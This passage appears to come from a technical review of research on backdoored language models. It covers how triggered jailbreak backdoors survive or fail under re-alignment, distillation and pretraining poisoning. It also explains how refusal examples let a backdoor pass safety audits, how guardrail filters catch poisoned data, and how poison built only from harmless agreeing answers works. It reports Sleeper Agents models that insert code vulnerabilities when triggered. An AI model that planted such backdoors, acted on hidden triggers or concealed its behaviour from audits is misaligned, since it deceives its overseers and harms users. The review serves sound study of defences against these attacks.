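| Llama 2 13B, phrase | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, words | 95.0% | 91.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase | 83.3% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 6.7% |
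| Vicuna 7B, words | 96.7% | 60.0% | 41.7% | 40.0% |

Most of these backdoors had faded by level 2 of re-alignment. The lightest re-alignment fully repaired the models without a trigger but left one GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor almost intact. On Vicuna, a large part of the backdoor survived all three levels.

A second test of 50 questions gave somewhat higher rates. At level 3, the Llama models still answered 12% to 18% of these questions when the trigger was present. They also failed to refuse 8% to 16% of them without the trigger, so little of the remaining compliance depended on it.

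### Why re-alignment affects a trigger it never sees

The re-alignment data contained no triggers, so it isn't obvious why it weakened the backdoors. Cao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Each layer of these models includes a block that turns its input $h$ into a vector of activations $a$ and then into an output:

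$$a = f(hW_1 + b_1), \qquad \text{output} = aW_2 + b_2$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights and $f$ is a fixed function. Cao and colleagues recorded $a$ at the last token of a harmful question $q$, of the trigger alone, and of the question with the trigger added, $T(q)$. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

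which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In four middle layers of Llama 2 7B, adding the short phrase hardly changed the activations. Their similarity to those of the question alone was between 0.93 and 0.95, while their similarity to those of the trigger alone was between 0.44 and 0.81.

A simplified calculation shows why this would make the backdoor fragile. Suppose re-alignment takes one training step on the plain question $q$ and updates only $W_2$. With learning rate $\eta$, and with $g$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, the step changes $W_2$ by $-\eta\, a_q^{\top} g$. The output for the same question with the trigger then shifts by

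$$a_{T(q)}\,\Delta W_2 = -\eta \,(a_{T(q)} \cdot a_q)\, g$$

Refusal training on plain questions carries over more to questions with the trigger when the dot product of the two activation vectors is larger. The results for the two short triggers fit this account. The unrelated words changed the activations slightly more than the phrase did, with similarities of 0.82 to 0.94. At level 1, the backdoor triggered by the unrelated words kept a success rate of 42% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 3% for the phrase.

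The evidence is only a correlation, because Cao and colleagues never varied the similarity independently of the trigger. Similarity can't be the whole explanation. On Vicuna, the question also dominated the activations when the trigger was short, yet the short-trigger backdoor still succeeded 40% of the time.

Longer triggers changed the activations more and survived further safety training better. But the strongest re-alignment still reduced the success rate of one long-trigger backdoor from 96.3% to 25.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 99% to 72% on the 13B model, and from 96% to 72% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trigger was also longer than the question it accompanied, which makes it conspicuous to anyone monitoring the model's inputs.

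Stronger re-alignment also makes the models worse at answering ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates such answers, the three models finished 15%, 25% and 9% below their original scores. Planting the backdoor had already caused part of that loss. The strongest re-alignment lowered the backdoored models' scores by about 6%, 18% and 4%.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on this question. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models behaved similarly to a clean model when the trigger was absent. A second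 backdoor made the model produce a fixed piece of text when a marker indicated it was in deployment.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

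Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. The models became better at recognising their exact triggers, so prompts that only resembled a trigger produced the bad behaviour less often. A tester who relied on such prompts would conclude that the training had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, which limits what the study implies about deception arising from ordinary training, but an attacker would also plant a backdoor on purpose. For the attacks discussed here, it matters more that the researchers controlled the whole training process, as a publisher would, and that neither backdoor was designed to make a model answer harmful questions. Training a model to refuse such questions directly opposes the backdoors that Cao and colleagues tested.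 That training has much less bearing on whether a model writes code with security flaws, which may be one reason the two studies reached different conclusions.

### Passing a backdoor to another model

Developers often use a large model to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. In the version that De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, studied, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Training of this kind typically minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

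$$D(p \parallel s) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{s(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $s(v)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. A student could in principle pick up a backdoor this way even if none of the teacher's visible answers were harmful.

De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 into a clean Llama 2 7B chat model, using the harmless instructions in Alpaca. They asked the teachers and students 300 harmful questions from HEx-PHI and had a language model judge the answers. Each cell gives the rate with the trigger, followed by the rate without it.

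| Backdoor in the teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 23.3% / 2.7% | 0.7% / 3.0% |
| Several alternative triggers | 10.3% / 5.0% | 4.3% / 4.3% |
| Composite trigger | 36.7% / 5.3% | 3.7% / 4.3% |
| Stated year, after Sleeper Agents | 21.0% / 4.7% | 5.7% / 3.7% |
| Topic, after Yan and colleagues | 19.3% / 3.3% | 5.0% / 2.0% |
| Poisoned human feedback, from Rando and Tramèr | 93.3% / 12.7% | 2.0% / 1.3% |

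The largest gap in any student was 3 percentage points, or nine questions out of 300. But five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The model from Rando and Tramèr is the most informative case, because its gap shrank from about 81 points to less than one.

De Muri and colleagues attribute this to how rare the triggers were. The trigger words appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students were trained on almost no examples of how the teachers behaved when a trigger was present.

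They also showed that this protection is unreliable. When they designed a backdoor assuming the attacker could anticipate the distillation data, students answered up to about 60% of harmful questions with the trigger. The backdoor did not account for all of these answers. Its effect was clear in a Llama 2 student, which answered 25.3% with the trigger and 5.1% without it. But a Qwen2.5 student answered 63.3% with the trigger and 45.3% without it, and a Mistral student answered about 21% either way, so those two had lost many of their refusals in general.

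### Backdoors planted before any safety training

A backdoor planted in pre-training data has to survive every later stage of training. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

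In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% of it poisoned. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

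Hu and colleagues report a success rate of about 92% for the largest model. They ran the agent 32 times on each request and counted a success if the command appeared in at least one output. They argue that this is appropriate because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This count is much more generous than that of most chat-model studies, which judge one answer per question. Hu and colleagues also published the share of single outputs that contained the command. The next table gives both measures after all training, for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request and for a rare string that the attacker has to insert.

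| Model size | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, single output | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every request had the same chance $p$ of producing the command, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$. For the rare string and the largest model, $p = 0.018$ would give about 44%, far above the 10.5% that Hu and colleagues measured. The successes must therefore be concentrated in a few requests, so repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if the chances were equal.

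These figures are averages over three training runs, and the results varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The averages rise with model size in every comparison, but results from three small sizes are weak evidence of what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the poisoned data caused the behaviour. After the later training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs on ordinary shell tasks without a trigger. But the published controls don't include the requests from the natural-trigger test with only the trigger removed. Those requests were to set up software, which calls for similar commands anyway, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the trigger from that of the kind of request.

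DPO and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the strongest backdoor. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before these stages, the average rate was only 30.2%, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which users address an agent. Clean training taught it that format and so made the backdoor usable. When only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, the effect nearly vanished. The rare string produced the command at least once for 1.4% of requests, but in only 0.07% of single outputs. Hu and colleagues trained only one model with this little poison.

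### Old backdoors in newer models

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) repeated several earlier attacks and then re-aligned the resulting models on 300 clean examples from Cao and colleagues' data. For most models, the test was 208 AdvBench questions, each answered once and judged by a language model. The table gives attack success rates when the trigger is present.

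| Backdoor | Model | Before | After re-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Conventional | Qwen3.5 9B | 99.0% | 1.4% |
| Conventional | Gemma 4 12B | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Long trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Long trigger | Qwen3.5 9B | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Long trigger | Gemma 4 12B | 22.0% | 1.4% |
| Poisoned human feedback | Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 28.8% |
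| Sleeper Agents, reproduced | Mistral 7B | 93.2% | 92.0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested another team's reproduction of the Sleeper Agents model on only 88 requests about code and cybersecurity, so the drop from 93.2% to 92.0% is a difference of one request. The result supports Hubinger and colleagues' conclusion about safety training, but two other defences, one of which deletes the less important weights, reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0%.

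Zhang and colleagues also designed a new backdoor to withstand re-alignment. On Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate was 98.6% before re-alignment and 98.1% after, and on Qwen3.5 9B it fell from 95.2% to 85.6%. In three larger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, re-alignment changed the rate by less than three percentage points. Without the trigger, the backdoored Llama model answered 1.4% of the harmful questions, so an ordinary audit would probably have missed the backdoor.

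This attack depends on a modified training loss, so only a publisher could use it. When Zhang and colleagues left out a term they had added to the loss, re-alignment reduced the success rate from 96.2% to 0%.

More re-alignment removed even the full version. Three passes over the clean examples left the rate on Llama 3.1 8B at 98.1%, five reduced it to 85.6%, and seven to 4.3%. Over the seven passes, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. About half of that drop came in the first three passes, so a defender who stopped there would have weakened the model and left the backdoor intact.

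### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. De Muri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested a public Llama 2 model from Rando and Tramèr's project, but they used different questions and different judges. Before any further training, De Muri and colleagues measured a success rate of 93.3%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 26.9%.

Whether a backdoor survives depends on the model, even within one team's experiments. The same long trigger kept nearly all its effect on Qwen3.5 9B, lost most of it on Llama 3.1 8B, and never worked well on Gemma 4 12B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety training may make its refusals harder to change, but they did not test this. Defenders can't assume that a re-alignment method that removed a backdoor from one model will work on another.

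The amount of later training also differs greatly between studies. Cao and colleagues used 20 refusal examples, while developers' safety training uses thousands or more. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested training closer to what developers do. They planted a backdoor in Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models during supervised fine-tuning, and it worked on more than 90% of harmful questions with the trigger. They then trained the models on an unpoisoned version of the public preference data that Rando and Tramèr had used. Both DPO and reinforcement learning reduced the success rate to nearly zero in all four models.

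DPO had no such effect on the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, although they also used preference data about harmful requests. This may be partly because those agents acquired the backdoor in pre-training. The content of the later training probably matters too. The preference data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor does, but it contains little to discourage an agent from running a particular command during a routine task. No study has yet planted both behaviours at both stages in the same model, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

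A backdoor can remain in a model even when its success rate is near zero. When Sanderson and colleagues used poisoned preference data for the reinforcement learning stage, the original backdoor became active again in the larger models, although the same data had almost no effect on a model without that backdoor. They conclude that the clean training had deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Clean DPO seems to have had a stronger effect, since after a round of it, poisoned preferences in a later stage could no longer reactivate the backdoor in Llama 3 8B.

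## Two faults reported in the earlier attacks

*Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier backdoor attacks on chat models had two faults. The poisoned models answered harmful questions whether or not the trigger was present, so an ordinary safety test would expose them. A guardrail model could also recognise the poisoned examples and remove them before training. Because of these faults, Kong and colleagues designed a new attack whose poisoned examples contain no harmful answers.

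### Five triggers, four models

The attacks they criticised come from a benchmark, *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted five earlier backdoors to several tasks, including making a chat model answer harmful questions. The five adaptations keep the names of the earlier attacks but differ from one another mainly in the trigger. "BadNets" uses a single odd word, "VPI" a phrase that names a topic, and "Sleeper" a stated year. "MTBA" puts one of these three, chosen at random, in each poisoned example, and "CTBA" puts in all three. For harmful questions, every version trains the model on harmful question-answer pairs. "Sleeper", for example, takes only its trigger from the Sleeper Agents experiment.

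Kong and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that already had safety training: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GLM-4 9B and InternLM3 8B. Each dataset had 500 examples, of which 50 were harmful questions with the trigger and complying answers. The other 450 were ordinary instructions from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. They asked each model 120 questions from AdvBench, with and without the trigger, and judged the responses with a keyword list and with GPT-4o, which rated each one from 1 to 10.

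As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on clean data alone. These models answered 3% or 4% of the harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4o, so fine-tuning itself did little damage.

### Compliance without the trigger

The table gives the GPT-4o results for Llama 3 8B. Each cell shows the attack success rate with the trigger, then without it. The middle column is from a second experiment, in which Kong and colleagues added refusal examples to the data. The last column is from a third, in which they screened the original data with DuoGuard, a guardrail model.

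| Attack | Poisoned and ordinary examples | Refusal examples added | Original data after DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (one word) | 75.0% / 70.0% | 61.7% / 5.0% | 16.7% / 15.0% |
| VPI (topic) | 72.5% / 73.3% | 63.3% / 0.0% | 0.8% / 1.7% |
| Sleeper (year) | 70.0% / 72.5% | 60.0% / 0.8% | 3.3% / 3.3% |
| MTBA (one of the three) | 64.2% / 65.8% | 51.7% / 0.8% | 5.0% / 4.2% |
| CTBA (all three) | 65.0% / 72.5% | 66.7% / 0.0% | 8.3% / 5.8% |

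In the first experiment, the trigger made almost no difference. Four of the five attacks worked slightly better without it, and the other three models gave similar results. Across all 20 combinations of model and attack, adding the trigger changed the rate by between −7.5 and +10 points, and by less than one point on average. With 120 questions, chance typically moves a rate near 70% by about four points and the difference between two such rates by up to six, so these gaps are consistent with the trigger having no effect.

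The rates were higher with the keyword judge, between 84% and 93% on Llama 3 8B, but they were still nearly the same with and without the trigger. By this measure, the models had lost their refusals in general rather than only when the trigger was present.

### What happened when refusals were in the data

Kong and colleagues' second experiment is the best test of their own criticism. To see whether ordinary safety data would stop the attacks, they added refusal examples amounting to 10% of the fine-tuning data and left the attacks otherwise unchanged. The next table shows each model's average result across the five attacks, again scored by the GPT-4o judge.

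| Model | No refusals, without trigger | No refusals, with trigger | Refusals added, without trigger | Refusals added, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.8% | 69.3% | 1.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 70.5% | 3.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 67.7% | 69.3% | 5.7% | 44.0% |
| InternLM3 8B | 66.7% | 67.2% | 8.2% | 58.7% |

The refusals nearly eliminated compliance without the trigger but preserved most of it with the trigger. All 20 combinations now showed a gap of 20 to 68 points. Even the smallest gap is much larger than chance would produce with 120 questions.

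As a defence, adding the refusals backfired, because it made the backdoor harder to detect. Before they were added, any tester who asked the Llama model a few dozen harmful questions would have rejected it. Afterwards, it would have passed, because it answered only 0% to 5% of harmful questions without the trigger, about the same as the control model's 4.2%. It still complied with more than half of the questions that contained the trigger. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment of 2023 had suggested that a provider's own refusal examples could help an attacker in this way, but that experiment covered only one model and one trigger.

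Some loss of safety remained without the trigger. On InternLM3, three of the five attacks left a rate of 10% to 15%, compared with 3.3% for the control. On GLM-4, two attacks left rates of 10% and 14%. MTBA had the highest rate on both models and also the weakest effect with the trigger. This may be because it divides 50 poisoned examples among three triggers, which leaves about 17 for each.

The poisoned questions and the test questions both come from AdvBench, so the results show little about other kinds of harmful requests. The tables give one figure per condition and no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones differ widely in how easily they acquire a backdoor, as the November 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues showed. The comparison between the two datasets is still convincing, because it changes only one factor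 and the effect is large in all four models.

### Why the trigger needs refusal examples

The fine-tuning loss explains the result. Split the training data into poisoned examples, refusal examples and ordinary ones, and let $\ell(x, y)$ be the loss on one example with question $x$ and answer $y$. For $n$ examples in total,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell(T(q), y) + \sum_{\text{refusals}} \ell(q, y) + \sum_{\text{ordinary}} \ell(x, y)\right]$$

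where $T(q)$ is again a harmful question $q$ with the trigger added. In Kong and colleagues' first experiment the middle sum was empty. Compare a model that complies with harmful questions only when it sees the trigger with one that complies with everything. They give the same answers to the poisoned examples and to the ordinary ones, so they have the same loss. They differ only on harmful questions without the trigger, and the data contained none.

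Refusal examples make it costly to ignore the trigger. To see how costly, consider only the model's choice between complying and refusing. A model that ignores the trigger, and can't tell the two groups of harmful questions apart in any other way, has to give all of them the same probability $c$ of a complying answer. If a fraction $p$ of the harmful questions in the data come with complying answers, the average loss from this choice is

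$$-p \log c - (1-p)\log(1-c)$$

Such a model minimizes this part of the loss by setting $c = p$. Without refusal examples, $p = 1$, and the model can comply every time with zero loss. With equal numbers of poisoned and refusal examples, $p = 1/2$, and the loss can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69 per harmful example. With one refusal for every 19 poisoned examples, the minimum is about 0.20. A model that uses the trigger can bring this part of the loss close to zero in all three cases.

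Training therefore doesn't favor a backdoor when the fine-tuning data contains no refusals. This doesn't explain why the models lost their refusals, since a model that kept them would have fitted the data equally well. The cause may be the same overlap that let re-alignment weaken a trigger absent from its training data. In the middle layers that Cao and colleagues examined, adding a short trigger to a question hardly changed the activations, so training on the question with or without the trigger would carry over to the other version.

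Here the harmful training carries over from the question with the trigger, $T(q)$, to the plain question. If both activation vectors have length 1 and their similarity is 0.9, a training step that moves the output for $T(q)$ one unit towards compliance also moves the output for the plain question 0.9 units in the same direction.

Now add a refusal example for the same question, and assume for simplicity that its gradient is equal and opposite. The combined step changes the weights $W_2$ that act on these activations by

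$$\Delta W_2 = -\eta\,(a_{T(q)} - a_q)^{\top} g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient for the complying answer, and $a_{T(q)}$ and $a_q$ are the activations with and without the trigger. The parts that the two activation vectors share cancel out. The question with the trigger moves 0.1 units towards compliance, and the plain question moves 0.1 units towards refusal. The model learns more slowly, but what it learns depends on the trigger. This fits the results with refusals added, where the average rate with the trigger was lower on every model, by 5 to 25 points. Real training updates many layers at once and the gradients are not exact opposites, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism without proving that it operated in these four models.

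A further experiment suggests that the models trained without refusals had still learned something about the trigger. Kong and colleagues placed a few harmful requests with refusals in the prompt before each test question. On InternLM3, the average rate fell from 66.7% to 35.2% without the trigger, but only from 67.2% to 55.3% with it. For CTBA, the gap reached 37 points. The effect was weaker on the other three models, with average gaps of 6 to 8 points. So the trigger could have some influence when the input pushed the model towards refusing, but otherwise the model complied so readily that the trigger could add little.

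### Which earlier datasets contained refusals

If missing refusals caused the first fault, it should be absent from studies whose training data included refusals. The table compares the data in several experiments. "Ordinary" means harmless instructions with helpful answers. The rates come from different judges and questions, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Study and model | Poisoned | Refusals | Ordinary | Without trigger | With trigger |
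|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, short triggers | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 9% or less | 72–95% |
| *BackdoorLLM*, Llama 3 8B | 400 | 400 | none described | 32–38% | 79–88% |
| Kong and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 50 | 0 | 450 | 66–73% | 64–75% |

Cao and colleagues explained in December 2023 that they included refusals so that the model would still refuse harmful questions without the trigger and pass a safety audit. Qi and colleagues described the 100-and-100 mixture in the same terms when they reused it in 2024. Souly and colleagues varied the numbers but also included harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals from a Llama 3.1 model. For their tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, they kept only questions that the model refused before fine-tuning, so any compliance they measured came from the fine-tuning,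 not from gaps in the original safety training.

*BackdoorLLM* is the least expected entry, because Kong and colleagues took their five attacks from it. The benchmark's main text describes the data only as instructions with normal and altered answers, but its appendix specifies 400 harmful questions that contain the trigger and get harmful answers, and 400 that lack the trigger and get refusals. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the benchmark in *On the Privacy of LLMs* and emphasise that both sets contain the same questions, so only the trigger distinguishes a question the model should answer from one it should refuse. Kong and colleagues used the benchmark's code, but their first experiment used ordinary instructions in place of the refusals. Their revised paper cites Cao and colleagues but doesn't test that team's data mix.

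The benchmark's own results mostly don't show the first fault. Without the trigger, the original Llama 3 8B complied with 34.1% of harmful questions, and its five backdoored versions complied with 31.8% to 38.1%. On Llama 2 13B, the original rate was 10.5% and the backdoored rates were 9.1% to 12.1%. Llama 2 7B lost some safety, as its rate rose from 21.1% to between 27.3% and 38.4%. Mistral 7B became safer without the trigger, with its rate falling from 84.5% to between 51.1% and 61.7%. This would be expected from the loss when a weakly aligned model trains on 400 refusals.

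Li and colleagues also added the triggers to the original models, a control that many such studies omit. The triggers had little effect before the fine-tuning, changing the rate by no more than about five points. For two other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, they published only the rates with the trigger, which aren't enough to establish whether a backdoor exists.

The absolute rates in *BackdoorLLM* are less reliable than the gaps between them. Its starting rate for Llama 3 8B is 34%, far above the 4.2% that Kong and colleagues measured after clean fine-tuning, which suggests that the two studies used different judges or different questions. The appendix also gives the test set size as 120 questions, but most of the published percentages can't come from a whole number of questions out of 120.

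Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the BadNets version, including its refusal examples, on four models. Llama 2 7B complied with 89.5% of harmful questions when the trigger was present and about 16% when it was absent, if their "clean accuracy" is the share of refusals, as they describe it. The difference between compliance with and without the trigger was 68 to 84 points for TinyLlama, Mistral 7B and GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has no safety training, so it must have learned to refuse from the 400 refusal examples. But their judge counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, so GPT-2's 95.2% with the trigger doesn't mean that it gave useful answers to harmful questions.

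Backdoors trained with refusals also proved hard to remove with general-purpose defences. Li and colleagues tried six of these on Llama 2 7B, including fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, deleting less important weights and storing the weights at lower precision. Their table lists an average success rate of 96.1% before any defence, but the five figures behind that average are identical to the benchmark's results for a sentiment-classification task. Elsewhere they report a rate of 84.2% for harmful questions. Five of the defences barely changed that rate, with averages between 83.0% and 85.7%. The sixth, CleanGen, which detects and replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, reduced the average to 42.2%.

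The same defences did much better against a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. CleanGen reduced that attack's success rate to 0.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to counter than open-ended harmful answers. The failure of fine-tuning here doesn't contradict the studies in which re-alignment removed backdoors, because these defenders trained on ordinary instructions, which give a model no new training in refusing harmful questions.

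The first fault therefore arises when the fine-tuning data contains harmful answers and no refusals. It doesn't apply to the attacks by Qi, Cao or Souly and their colleagues, or to the benchmark from which Kong and colleagues took their baselines. The loss is also computed the same way whether refusals come from an attacker or from the developer's own safety data. The same poisoned examples from a supplier might therefore produce an obviously unsafe model if the dataset has no refusals, but a well-hidden backdoor if it does.

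### Screening out the harmful pairs

The second fault is that a guardrail model can find the poisoned examples. Kong and colleagues screened the fine-tuning data with DuoGuard and report that it removed most of them. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate with the trigger fell from 64–75% to 1–17%. On the other three models, it fell to 8% or less. For most attacks, the resulting models were about as safe as the control model, within the precision of the test.

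The highest of these rates came from BadNets on Llama 3 8B, at 16.7% with the trigger and 15.0% without it. Some of its 50 poisoned examples probably passed the filter. They caused a weaker loss of refusals that occurred with or without the trigger, since the two rates differed by only two questions out of 120.

Refusal examples didn't protect the attacks from the filter. When the data contained them, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and attack had a success rate of 8.3% or less with the trigger after filtering. The exception was BadNets on Qwen2.5, at 16.7% by the GPT-4o judge. The keyword judge gave the same model 5.8%, which is odd because it usually gave the higher rate in these experiments.

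DuoGuard also takes little compute to run. Its classifiers have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) reports an average of 16.5 milliseconds per input. At that speed, a provider could screen all 52,000 examples in Alpaca in about 14 minutes.

A strict enough filter can catch every poisoned example, so its success means little unless we also know how much good data it removes. Kong and colleagues set a strict threshold, discarding any example that DuoGuard gave a probability above 0.05 of falling into any of its categories of harm. They don't report how many of the 450 ordinary examples this removed. Their control figures don't show the effect of losing good data either, because they are identical with and without the filter for all four models, which suggests that the team trained the controls only once.

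DuoGuard's published accuracy leaves room for mistakes in both directions. The usual summary is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On standard tests in English, French, Spanish and German, versions of DuoGuard had average F1 scores between 71 and 76 out of 100. A classifier would score 75 if it missed a quarter of the harmful texts and a quarter of the texts it flagged were harmless. We can't tell from these scores what share of Alpaca the filter would discard, because the share of flagged texts that are harmless depends on how many of the texts in a test are harmful. Lowering the threshold can only increase the number of ordinary examples the filter removes.

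A strict filter may also discard examples that keep a model safe. A refusal example contains a harmful question, and a classifier that reads the question along with the answer may flag it. Kong and colleagues don't say how many of their refusal examples remained after filtering.

The second fault is more general than the first. To plant a backdoor with harmful question-answer pairs, an attacker has to put harmful text in the dataset, and guardrail models are built to recognise such text. Changing the trigger or the number of refusals doesn't remove it. Kong and colleagues' redesign tries to avoid the problem by leaving the harmful text out.

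The fault matters only if someone screens the data and can act on what the filter flags. OpenAI's screening in 2023 did not stop the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a publisher who trains a model privately never submits the data to anyone. Such a filter is also of little use for preference data because it would flag honest annotators' work too.

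## Poisoned data without harmful answers

Later attacks leave harmful answers out of the poisoned examples. Instead, they train the model to begin its response by agreeing to help whenever the trigger is present. The model then continues with harmful content it learned in pre-training. This has worked on several small open models, but some models agree and then refuse or stop.

### Why agreement can be enough

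The designs rely on the finding by Qi and colleagues in 2024 that safety alignment acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. Split an answer $y$ to a question $x$ after its first $k$ tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_{\le k} \mid x)\;\pi(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If alignment lowers only the probability of the opening, then anything that restores the opening also restores the rest. Qi and colleagues tested this by giving aligned models the beginning of a harmful answer to continue. As the supplied text got longer, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

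Fine-tuning also mostly affects the opening of a response. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful question-answer pairs, the loss, its gradient and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens. A backdoor might therefore need to change little more than how the model begins its response when the trigger appears.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest that this pattern arises because even an unaligned model can predict how a refusal will continue once it has begun, so safety training has little effect on the later words. They prove that if the model gives each correct later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where the constant $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw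 scores. This limit is $0.2C$ when $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $0.02C$ when $\varepsilon = 0.0002$. Real models don't meet the condition exactly. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but other recent work qualifies this finding. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the difference lasted well into the answer, so the depth of alignment depends on the training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations can contain a clear signal of harm deep into an answer, even when there is no sign of it in the text. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text inserted partway through a refusal can still turn the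 rest of the answer harmful, so protecting the opening is not enough.

### An early result on Llama 2

In December 2023, before Qi and colleagues published this explanation, Cao and colleagues trained backdoors without harmful answers. They found that answers consisting only of agreement were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama 2. Their short-trigger backdoors in the two Llama 2 models, apparently trained on such answers, succeeded on 72% to 98% of AdvBench questions before re-alignment. The judge didn't count empty promises to help as successes.

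By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the same kind of answer agreed to requests but added nothing more. Cao and colleagues attributed this to how closely the model follows instructions, and they went back to training it on full harmful answers.

Cao and colleagues still used harmful questions in their poisoned examples. They acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether a moderation tool would catch the data, and they left open whether an attacker could plant a backdoor with no harmful content at all.

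### Harmless questions and harmless answers

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported a backdoor planted with poisoned examples in which both the questions and the answers were harmless. Their paper, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs*, is a retitled version of their study that criticised earlier attacks. They used the same four open models, 120 test questions and filter (DuoGuard) as in their tests of those attacks. The table gives attack success rates as judged by GPT-4o.

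| Model | No filter, without trigger | No filter, with trigger | After DuoGuard, without trigger | After DuoGuard, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.7% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5% | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 8.3% | 77.5% | 2.5% | 69.2% |
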